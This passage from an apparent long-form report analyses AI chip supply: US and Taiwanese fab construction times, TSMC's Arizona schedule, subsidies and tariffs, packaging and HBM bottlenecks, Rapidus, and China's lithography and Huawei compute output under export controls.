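Both sources find that fabs take longer in the United States than in Taiwan, but they disagree on how much longer. VerWey calculates that American fabs of the 2010s took 43 percent longer, while Exyte reports that American fabs take almost twice as long. Exyte's figure for Taiwan comes from one very large fab, whose owner Blaschitz did not name, so it may be closer to a record time than to an average. VerWey's American average for the 2010s covers only 22 projects and does not adjust for the type of fab.

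VerWey blames permits for part of the gap and cites a 2017 White House report that called the permitting process "slow, unpredictable, and lacking in transparency". But he measures from the start of construction, so his figures leave out time spent getting the permits a company needs before breaking ground. Most of the 38 percent rise in American construction times between the 1990s and the 2010s must therefore have other causes.

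Blaschitz's main explanation is experience. He said construction drawings in Taiwan contain only about half the detail of Western ones because the crews do this work every day and know what to do. Construction in the United States also costs about twice as much, although the machines cost roughly the same. Crews that go straight from one fab to the next have more chances to improve, and VerWey's figures fit this explanation. Companies started 55 new fabs in the United States in the 1990s but only 22 in the 2010s, while the number in China rose from 14 to 95.

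In a closer comparison, TSMC took about a year less to bring its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, to volume production than its first in Arizona. It started building the Arizona fab in April 2021 and the Kumamoto fab a year later, and both reached volume production in late 2024. The Kumamoto fab makes older and simpler chips, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

Immigration rules can delay chips as well as research. In July 2023 TSMC said it did not have enough skilled workers in Arizona to install its equipment and would send technicians from Taiwan. A local union objected to giving them visas. After immigration officers detained more than 300 South Korean workers at a battery plant under construction in Georgia in September 2025, Hyundai expected the plant to be delayed by at least two to three months.

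### Have TSMC's later Arizona fabs gone faster?

In May 2020 TSMC (2020) announced a fab in Arizona that would process 20,000 wafers a month. The company planned to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024. The first tools arrived in December 2022. Although the labor shortage led TSMC to postpone production to 2025, the fab reached high volume in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. Wei said in January 2026 that the fab's defect density was almost equal to that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan.

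| Arizona fab | Process node | Construction started | Volume production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3.5 years |
| Second | 3 nm | By December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | About 4.7 years |
| Third | 2 nm and its successor A16 | April 2025 | By the end of the decade (target) | Up to about 5 years |
| Fourth | Not specified | By April 2026 | By 2030 (reported) | About 4 years |
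| Fifth | Not specified | December 4, 2026 | No date announced | – |

The second fab has been slower overall. When TSMC (2022) announced it, the company expected 3 nm production to start in 2026. It later postponed this to 2028, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). In October 2026 TSMC narrowed the target to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's investor call. The fab will open about a year later than TSMC first planned, although many reports describe it as ahead of schedule.

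The last stage, from the first tools to volume production, seems to be getting faster. It took TSMC about two years at its first fab. TSMC finished the second building in 2025, planned to start moving in tools in the third quarter of 2026, and was installing them in October. If it meets its target, this stage will take about a year.

Permits have delayed TSMC's later fabs less than one might expect. The company started building the third fab within hours of receiving its permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*. In January 2026 it was still applying for permits for the fourth fab and a packaging plant, and by late April it had begun early construction on both (Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026)). A newcomer would probably wait longer, because a company adding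 to an existing campus already has land, water, power and officials who know the project.

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion, but these totals are a poor guide to when the factories will open. When an analyst asked about the schedule for the latest $100 billion, Wei said it would depend on the market, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab, President Trump put the investment at $365 billion. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reported that TSMC corrected the figure to $265 billion and gave no production date for the fab.

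### Packaging and memory

A processor made at TSMC's Arizona fab needs advanced packaging, which joins it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), before it can be used in an AI server. TSMC has no plant in Arizona that can do this, so it sends wafers for AI processors to Taiwan. Its two planned packaging plants in Arizona should reportedly open by 2028, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, is also building a plant nearby and hopes to start production in early 2028.

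The flight to Taiwan adds only days. A shortage of packaging capacity or memory can cause much longer delays, because a finished accelerator needs all the parts at once. The number of accelerators that a supply chain can complete each month is

*N* = min(*WdY*/*p*, *H*/*s*, *K*).

*W* is the number of wafers, *d* the number of processors per wafer, *Y* the yield and *p* the number of processors per accelerator. *H* is the supply of memory stacks, *s* the number of stacks per accelerator, and *K* the number of accelerators that the packaging plants can assemble.

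Nvidia's B200, for example, combines two large processors with eight stacks of memory. The fab imagined earlier makes 600,000 working processors a month, enough for 300,000 of these accelerators, which need 2.4 million memory stacks. If the memory makers can deliver only 1.6 million, the plants can finish 200,000 accelerators, and a third of the processors go into storage; a second fab would increase that surplus without adding any accelerators.

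Packaging plants are simpler than fabs and cheaper to expand. TSMC spends 10 to 20 percent of its capital budget on packaging, testing, mask-making and other items, compared with 70 to 80 percent on advanced wafer production. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that the company is turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi into one of the world's largest packaging centers.

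Memory is harder to expand, because each HBM stack consists of many memory chips, which also come from large fabs that take a long time to build. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of theirs in South Korea. The third supplier, the American company Micron, expects a new fab in Idaho to produce its first wafers in mid-2027. The latest HBM stacks also sit on a base chip that can require TSMC's 3 nm process, so memory and processors now compete for some of the same wafers. HBM is even scarcer in China, where export controls restrict foreign supplies.

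### The CHIPS Act, from law to output

Members of Congress introduced the CHIPS for America Act in June 2020. Congress approved the program in January 2021 but did not fund it until August 2022, about 26 months after the bill was introduced. It then provided about $52 billion, of which $39 billion was for manufacturing.

The Department of Commerce opened applications for CHIPS Act subsidies in February 2023. It agreed on preliminary terms with TSMC in April 2024 and made the award final in November 2024, 27 months after the law took effect. TSMC was to receive up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans. Its first Arizona fab reached volume production in the same quarter that the award became final.

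The grant therefore can't have sped up the first fab much, but the prospect of a grant may have helped bring the fab to Arizona. TSMC's 2020 announcement already mentioned a "commitment to support from the U.S. federal government and the State of Arizona".

The later fabs are a better test. TSMC announced the second fab four months after Congress provided the money and expects volume production there five years after the law passed. It added the third fab to its plans at the same time as the preliminary award, and production there may start seven years or more after the law passed. Companies receive the grants in installments as they reach agreed milestones, so the money mostly follows construction.

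The grant is also small compared with TSMC's own spending. It equals about a tenth of the $65 billion that TSMC then planned to spend on three fabs in Arizona, and about a tenth of its 2026 worldwide capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin of about 66 percent by 2 to 4 percentage points. With profits this high, it could have afforded to build in Arizona without the grant, although it might have built less.

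Subsidies also can't make up for a lack of customers. Intel announced two fabs in Ohio in January 2022 and hoped to start production in 2025. It later won up to $7.9 billion in CHIPS grants for its projects in four states, including Ohio. But its finances worsened and it had too few outside customers, and in February 2025 it delayed the opening of the first Ohio fab to 2030 or 2031.

### Tax credits, permits, tariffs and government shares

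The CHIPS Act also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of qualifying investment. In July 2025 Congress raised it to 35 percent for fabs and equipment that enter service in 2026 or later. If all the spending on a $20 billion fab qualified, the credit would be worth $7 billion, more than TSMC's grant. Companies don't have to compete for the credit or negotiate with the Department of Commerce, so it involves much less delay than a grant.

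The credit also gives companies a reason to hurry, because under the 2022 law it covers only projects that start construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab 27 days before that deadline. TSMC says it is expanding because of customer demand, which is certainly strong, but the deadline may well have affected the timing. Since the deadline applies to the start of construction, it can move a groundbreaking up by months or years without moving up the first chips by as much.

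Congress also tried to speed up permits. In October 2024 it exempted many CHIPS projects from review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they fund. A fab on private land that receives no federal money usually doesn't need this review, so the exemption mostly removed a delay that the subsidy had caused. Companies still need permits for air pollution and wastewater.

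The U.S. Department of Commerce presents TSMC's third fab as an early success of its Investment Accelerator, an office that helps large investors deal with regulation, but TSMC had planned the fab a year earlier, under the previous administration. The office may have helped with the last permit, and TSMC's immediate start suggests that the company had been waiting for that permit. Saving even a few months is useful. If faster permits let a fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month open five months sooner, it would process an extra 100,000 wafers. At 30 working processors per wafer, that is enough for three million processors the size of an H100. Still, five months is short compared with the four or five years that an Arizona fab takes.

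Tariffs mainly affect where companies build fabs. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, but exempted those meant for American data centers. The same month, the United States and Taiwan agreed on a trade deal that lets Taiwanese companies building fabs in the United States import 2.5 times the planned capacity free of chip tariffs. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits this deal for TSMC's latest expansion. A tariff threat can persuade a company to choose Arizona over Taiwan, but it doesn't speed up construction. A broad tariff would also raise chip prices for American AI developers in the years before the new fabs open.

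Government ownership has changed little so far. In August 2025 the United States took about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, almost all of which came from grants Intel had already won but not yet received. The deal gave Intel cash sooner and may have reassured potential customers, but the grants would have supported most of the same fabs anyway.

Demand has had the clearest effect on timing. TSMC spread work on its second Arizona fab over many years when customers seemed less hurried, then cut several quarters from the schedule once AI companies asked for more chips. No grant, tariff or permit reform is known to have had a comparable effect in Arizona.

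### Does a fab in Arizona ease the shortage?

A fab in Arizona adds to the world's supply only if TSMC would not have built the same capacity elsewhere. According to Wei, TSMC first estimates how much capacity its customers will need, then chooses locations based on customers' wishes and "a necessary level of government support". If a subsidy changes only where TSMC builds, the world gets the same number of chips, possibly later and at a higher cost.

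TSMC's plans for 3 nm chips, which many AI processors now use, give an idea of the delay.

| New 3 nm fab | Volume production planned for |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, another fab announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC expects the fab it announced in October to reach volume production within 15 to 20 months, although it probably began planning earlier. The second Arizona fab will have taken about 57 months from the start of construction. TSMC can add capacity even faster by converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs.

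Comparing added compute with the growth of total compute, as earlier sections did, understates a fab's contribution. A fab that opens in 2031 will make chips of 2031 design, so it benefits from most of the progress in the meantime. Its share of supply shrinks only as the world makes more wafers for AI. TSMC expects its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by roughly 55 percent a year, which probably overstates the growth in wafers, because prices are rising too. At that growth rate, a fab with 10 percent of today's AI wafer output would supply about 5 percent if it opened after 20 months, but only a little over 1 percent after 57 months.

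However, some of TSMC's capacity in Arizona would add to its total, rather than replace fabs in Taiwan, if the company is close to the limit of what it can build at home. Taiwan has limited land and power, and Wei told investors that he worried about its electricity supply. TSMC is already planning 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, as well as five or six abroad. It hasn't published anything that would show how much of the Arizona capacity is additional.

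The better argument for American fabs is that they insure against losing Taiwan's chip production to a Chinese invasion, a blockade or an earthquake. VerWey put Taiwan's share of leading-edge contract chipmaking at 92 percent in 2021. TSMC has said that its Arizona site, once complete, will have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2 nm and more advanced chips.

Suppose production in Taiwan stopped at that point, and fabs in Arizona kept making 30 percent of the usual number of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold per quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, so by the formula in the first section, a fall to 30 percent would undo ln(1/0.3)/ln 2.5 = 1.3 years of growth. This would be a severe shock, but developers could still add chips. With no fabs outside Taiwan, they would have to rely mostly on the chips they already owned.

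American fabs are still far from complete insurance against a blockade of Taiwan. Until advanced packaging plants open in the United States, a blockade would leave Arizona's AI processors without a large packaging base. American fabs also need memory from South Korea and many chemicals from Asia. TSMC introduces each new process node in Taiwan because its production engineers need to work closely with its researchers. During a blockade, Arizona might keep making current chips but would struggle to develop the next generation.

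Insurance is a good reason to subsidize fabs even if they cost more and open later than fabs in Taiwan. But subsidizing them does little for developers who are short of chips in 2027, and governments that promise both insurance and relief from that shortage from the same fab are likely to disappoint them.

### Rapidus and the limits of a fast building

Japan is trying to create a leading-edge chipmaker almost from nothing. Eight large companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in August 2022 to make 2 nm chips. They contributed only ¥7.3 billion (about $50 million), while the government had committed around ¥1.7 trillion (over $11 billion) by 2025. IBM supplied the basic technology, which it had developed in its research laboratories, but it no longer runs large chip factories.

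Rapidus built its fab in Hokkaido quickly. Construction began in September 2023, the first EUV machine was installed in December 2024, and a pilot line started in April 2025. That took 19 months, about the same as the Japanese average in VerWey's data, although a pilot line is much less than commercial production. Rapidus had made working 2 nm transistors by July 2025 and plans to start mass production in 2027.

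A government with enough money and local support can therefore build a very advanced fab in less than two years, even for a company that has never made a chip. But Rapidus still has to raise its yield and win customers, and money helps less with both. Rapidus processes wafers one at a time instead of in batches, partly so its engineers can learn from each result sooner. TSMC learns from many more wafers because it is already making 2 nm chips in high volume at two sites in Taiwan.

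Customers also need time to adopt a new process. Wei said that a chip designer needs two to three years to make full use of an advanced process, then another one to two years to ramp up production once the product is approved. A customer that started working with Rapidus in 2026 would reach full volume between 2029 and 2031, seven to nine years after Rapidus was founded. Wei's estimate may be self-serving, since he wants customers to stay with TSMC, but TSMC's own A14 process also takes five to seven years from the start of development to full production.

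Newcomers can try to save time by hiring an experienced manufacturer. In October 2026 Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. He insisted that TSMC would have to run it.

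## Making AI chips without foreign tools: China's case

Rapidus was able to buy the extreme ultraviolet machine in its fab from ASML, but Chinese chipmakers can't buy one. In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block a sale to China, and export controls have kept these machines out of the country ever since. China therefore has to develop its own machines before it can build a leading-edge fab around them, and developing them takes far longer than building the fab.

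AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, reports that each of ASML's photolithography machines has more than 100,000 components and that the company relies on 5,100 suppliers. An industry consortium began commercial development in 1997, 23 years before TSMC first used the machines for 5 nm chips.

### Printing lines narrower than the light allows

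A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The narrowest line it can print has a width of about

*R* = *k* × *λ*/*NA*,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. The factor *k* depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

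Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers (nm). Immersion DUV machines add a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them focus a wider cone of light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength.

| Type of machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Narrowest line in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
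| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |

"7 nm" is the name of a generation of chips, not the size of any part of them. Immersion DUV machines can make 7 nm chips if the chipmaker prints the densest layers in several passes (multipatterning). One pass prints every second line, and another prints the lines in between. TSMC made its first commercial 7 nm chips this way in 2018. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, does the same today with DUV machines that China stockpiled from ASML before restrictions took effect.

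Extra exposures reduce the yield, because each one can introduce defects or fail to line up with the one before. Suppose a chip has 20 demanding layers and each exposure leaves 99 percent of chips undamaged. One EUV exposure per layer would leave 82 percent of the chips undamaged (0.99^20), while four DUV exposures per layer would leave 45 percent (0.99^80). The fab would also need about four times as much machine time for these layers. American Affairs reports that SMIC has been under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing its ASML machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with "low and inconsistent yields".

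Defects ruin a larger share of large AI chips than of smaller chips, as in any new fab. This is probably why Huawei built its latest AI chip, the Ascend 950, from two pieces of silicon of about 4 square centimeters each, down from two of about 6.65 in its predecessor, the 910C. In *Huawei's roadmap to 2031*, Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70 percent of Huawei's phone processors work. At the same density of defects, the smaller size would raise the share of Ascend pieces that work from 18 to 35 percent.

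### What export controls block

The United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019 and extended the restrictions to China's whole chip industry in 2022, according to Lee (2026) in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* The controls now cover some of the things a chipmaker needs but barely affect others.

| What China needs | Main foreign suppliers | Access from China | Chinese alternative |
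|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Blocked | A prototype |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Many models blocked, older ones allowed for some fabs | First machines in testing |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Advanced types blocked since December 2024 | Early production at CXMT |
| Photoresist for DUV | Japanese companies | Imported, so open to future controls | Under 1 percent of the market |
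| Machines that bond stacked chips | EV Group, Besi | Mostly open | Chinese toolmakers are entering the market |

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, criticizes export controls for stopping only the most advanced equipment while toolmakers keep selling China "vast quantities" of other highly capable machines.

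The timing of the rules weakens them further. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) note in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months late or never. Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill that a congressional committee approved in April 2026, would also restrict servicing, which could affect ASML machines that Chinese fabs already own.

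### How much compute Huawei makes

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated its production from the supply of memory, since that is what currently limits it. The analysts added up the memory Huawei could get from each source, worked out how many chips this would support, and converted the chips into H100 equivalents. (One Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.)

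| Huawei chip | Source of its memory | Estimated production in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** |

These 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much compute. With the estimates most favorable to Huawei within the uncertainty ranges, the figure would be 6 percent. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and they are nearly seven times as powerful on average.

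The computing power of AI chips sold is currently growing 2.5-fold a year, so a 26-fold gap in output equals 3.6 years of growth (ln 26/ln 2.5). Including Chinese designers other than Huawei would not change the result much, because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute production. That assumption puts the national total at around 1.1 million H100 equivalents.

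The comparison uses the chips' advertised speed, which probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips spend more time idle. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. The speed of running a finished model, however, often depends more on how fast memory can deliver data than on how fast the chip computes. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

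Huawei also compensates by linking more chips together. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, but data moving between distant chips in Huawei's system passes through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published figures showing how well this works.

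### From too little memory to weak chips

About a third of the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate depend on stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which should run out this year, so Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis figures in which the company starts 30,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumed that Huawei gets 75 percent of the output at first and 65 percent later, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that it takes five months to get from the start of a wafer to a finished AI chip. Treating CXMT's figures as year-end rates and including this delay cuts the estimate for 2026 by three quarters.

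| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The total is the product of the two rows above it. Huawei's memory shortage eases considerably by 2028, but its chips fall further behind Nvidia's, so it would still produce only about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

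Huawei's chips fall behind because SMIC can't make transistors much smaller without EUV. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, and its next one will fit only about 20 percent more. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Huawei still plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but most of the gain will have to come from putting more silicon into each package. The 970 should come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

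Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits in its AI chips from 2030, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. Much of the equipment for stacking two layers is free of export controls, which may explain why Huawei chose the technique. It is starting with phone chips, and reports that partial stacking increased the density of its 2026 model by 54 percent. AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger and run much hotter. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

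Epoch AI also tried a very optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei's output would then equal 12 million to 18 million H100s a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

The forecasts for years after 2026 are less certain because they depend on the memory in Nvidia chips that don't exist yet and on yields that Chinese companies keep secret. But Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for 2028 still leave a gap of more than 20-fold, so Huawei would remain far behind even if the forecasts were moderately wrong.

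### Why SemiAnalysis expected fewer chips

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's production would fall in 2026. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to make about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought Huawei could not reach one million chips of any kind without more foreign memory.

They did not expect wafer supply to limit production. Their conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better chips was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. They calculated that Huawei could produce more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM.

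Epoch AI agrees that memory is the bottleneck, and its estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to the SemiAnalysis figure. This is partly a coincidence, because the 910C needs eight stacks of memory and the new 950DT needs only four. The five-fold difference in total production has two other causes:

- **Slower memory.** Patel and colleagues considered ordinary memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei put it in half of its 2026 chips anyway and gave those chips a narrower job. The 950PR is designed for the stage when a model reads a user's prompt, which takes a lot of computation but relatively little memory bandwidth.
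- **The stockpile.** Patel and colleagues expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that enough was left for 280,000 chips, and that HBM smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

Huawei therefore got around part of the shortage by making a less versatile chip. SemiAnalysis was right about the bottleneck but underestimated how far a designer could work around it. Production figures for 2027 should be a better test, because Huawei will have little of the old stockpile left.

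### The first Chinese immersion machines

In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). Aishengna was founded in 2023 and took in teams from two older Chinese lithography companies, Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES reported on July 30 that the first five had been delivered (*China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026). Chipmakers are now testing whether the machines can print 28 nm chips reliably.

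ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Aishengna's planned output is therefore about 4 percent of ASML's in 2026 and 12 percent in 2027. Twenty machines a year would matter more within China, which imported an average of 45 DUV machines a year between 2021 and 2024. But the Chinese machines are slower and less reliable, and some critical parts still come from Japan.

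China's EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. By late 2025, a government project had built a prototype with help from former ASML employees, partly using components from older ASML machines. It can produce EUV light, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) describes it as a prototype "with no chips".

The new DUV machines don't relieve any shortage yet, because SMIC already has enough ASML machines to make more AI processors than China has memory for. For now, the new machines are mainly insurance against a law such as the MATCH Act, much as American fabs are insurance against losing Taiwan.

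### Did the deliveries disprove the forecasts?

AI Futures Project had published its forecast a month earlier, and ChinaTechNews presented the deliveries as an embarrassment for the group. The forecast uses two methods to estimate when China will reach two milestones. One method measures how long the world's chip industry took to reach each milestone and adds that time to the date when China started. The other matches China's best machine to an old ASML model and counts the years ASML took to get from that model to the milestone.

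| Milestone, in large-scale commercial use | From the industry's history | From comparable ASML machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

Five machines in testing for 28 nm chips don't meet either milestone, but production began earlier than AI Futures Project had assumed. It had relied on reports that Yuliangsheng would begin mass production in 2027 at the earliest, with a machine similar to one that ASML introduced in 2009, and production began in 2026. The group had also written that Chinese chipmakers showed little interest in domestic lithography machines, but SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were all due to receive some in 2026.

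ASML took six years to get from its 2009 machine to one capable of making 7 nm chips, and TSMC began making such chips commercially three years later. By the group's method, if Aishengna reached the 2009 level in 2026 and continues at ASML's pace, China would reach the milestone between 2032 and 2035, one year earlier than previously forecast. Even this may be too optimistic, because the new machines need further testing.

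ASML's pace is also a weak guide because it reflects the history of a single company. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon in its EUV light source before switching to tin, a step a Chinese team can skip. China has hired former ASML employees, hacked the company several times and set aside $48 billion in the latest phase of its national chip fund, which explicitly targets lithography. Capable AI systems could write control software and improve simulations, help that ASML's engineers could not count on in the 2000s.

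Other differences would slow China down. ASML worked with the most advanced chipmakers and with suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers. TrendForce reports that Chinese chip executives have called their industry "small, fragmented and weak", with more than 180 companies making equipment for wafer fabrication. Even with AI, engineers would have to run real wafers through a machine for months to find out why some fail.

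Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines, along with EUV machines that would still not be ready for commercial use. This is compatible with the AI Futures forecast because he didn't specify large-scale 7 nm production. The early 2030s now seem a reasonable guess for DUV machines capable of 7 nm production. The evidence for changing the EUV date is much weaker because the forecast already included the prototype.

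### Faster ways to get compute

China can add compute much sooner by buying, renting or smuggling it, but other governments can close most of these routes quickly.

| Route | Time before the compute is usable | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | About seven months in 2026 | Washington or Beijing |
| Renting chips abroad | Days to months | Washington or the host country |
| Smuggling | Probably weeks to months | Customs officers and investigators |
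| Stockpiles | Almost none | Nobody, but they run out |

**Licensed imports.** In January 2026 the United States began considering applications to sell China the H200, an H100 with more memory. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but shipments were still minimal in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first deliveries came in August. Each buyer could reportedly receive up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

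Beijing then became the main obstacle by restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

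The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about two thirds of the computing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026. Approving their import would probably help Chinese developers more within a few months than any domestic fab could. It is unclear who has paid for the chips. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If that covered all 600,000, the average price would be only $4,000, far below what such processors cost.

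A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips by renting them in another country. Patel and colleagues reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, trained its Seed models on an American cloud service and could rent Nvidia's newest chips from Oracle and Google. Malaysia became a large market for data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies. There is no reliable public total for how much compute Chinese companies rent.

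A new American rule will make it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. It requires a license for advanced chips used in foreign data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies. The rule took effect on publication, November 19, 2026, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay for the data center requirement. Operators may bring in more chips before that requirement starts in mid-February 2027.

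Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million pieces of Ascend silicon. The November rule requires chipmakers to check unfamiliar customers more strictly, which should make such purchases harder to repeat.

Smuggled HBM arrived in China attached to chips that did not work, presumably so buyers could remove the memory. Epoch AI estimated the volume from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of over $40 billion, its compute output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

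The United States announced export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024, but didn't require full compliance until December 31. In those four weeks, Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks to China, more than half of the 13 million that Chinese companies stockpiled. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip uses eight stacks, so Samsung's shipments were enough for about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei's entire production in 2025.

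### Do export controls slow China down or build up its industry?

Patel and colleagues argue that the controls work, because the lack of HBM keeps Huawei's production far below what SMIC's wafers could support. China's requests in the 2025 trade talks also suggest that the memory controls hurt. Its officials asked the United States to relax them but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

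Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from each other. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but two years later it was the fourth-largest buyer in the world. SMIC is testing domestic lithography machines partly because it can't buy ASML's newer ones. The controls could also improve Chinese software, since Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips find the faults that Huawei needs to fix. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

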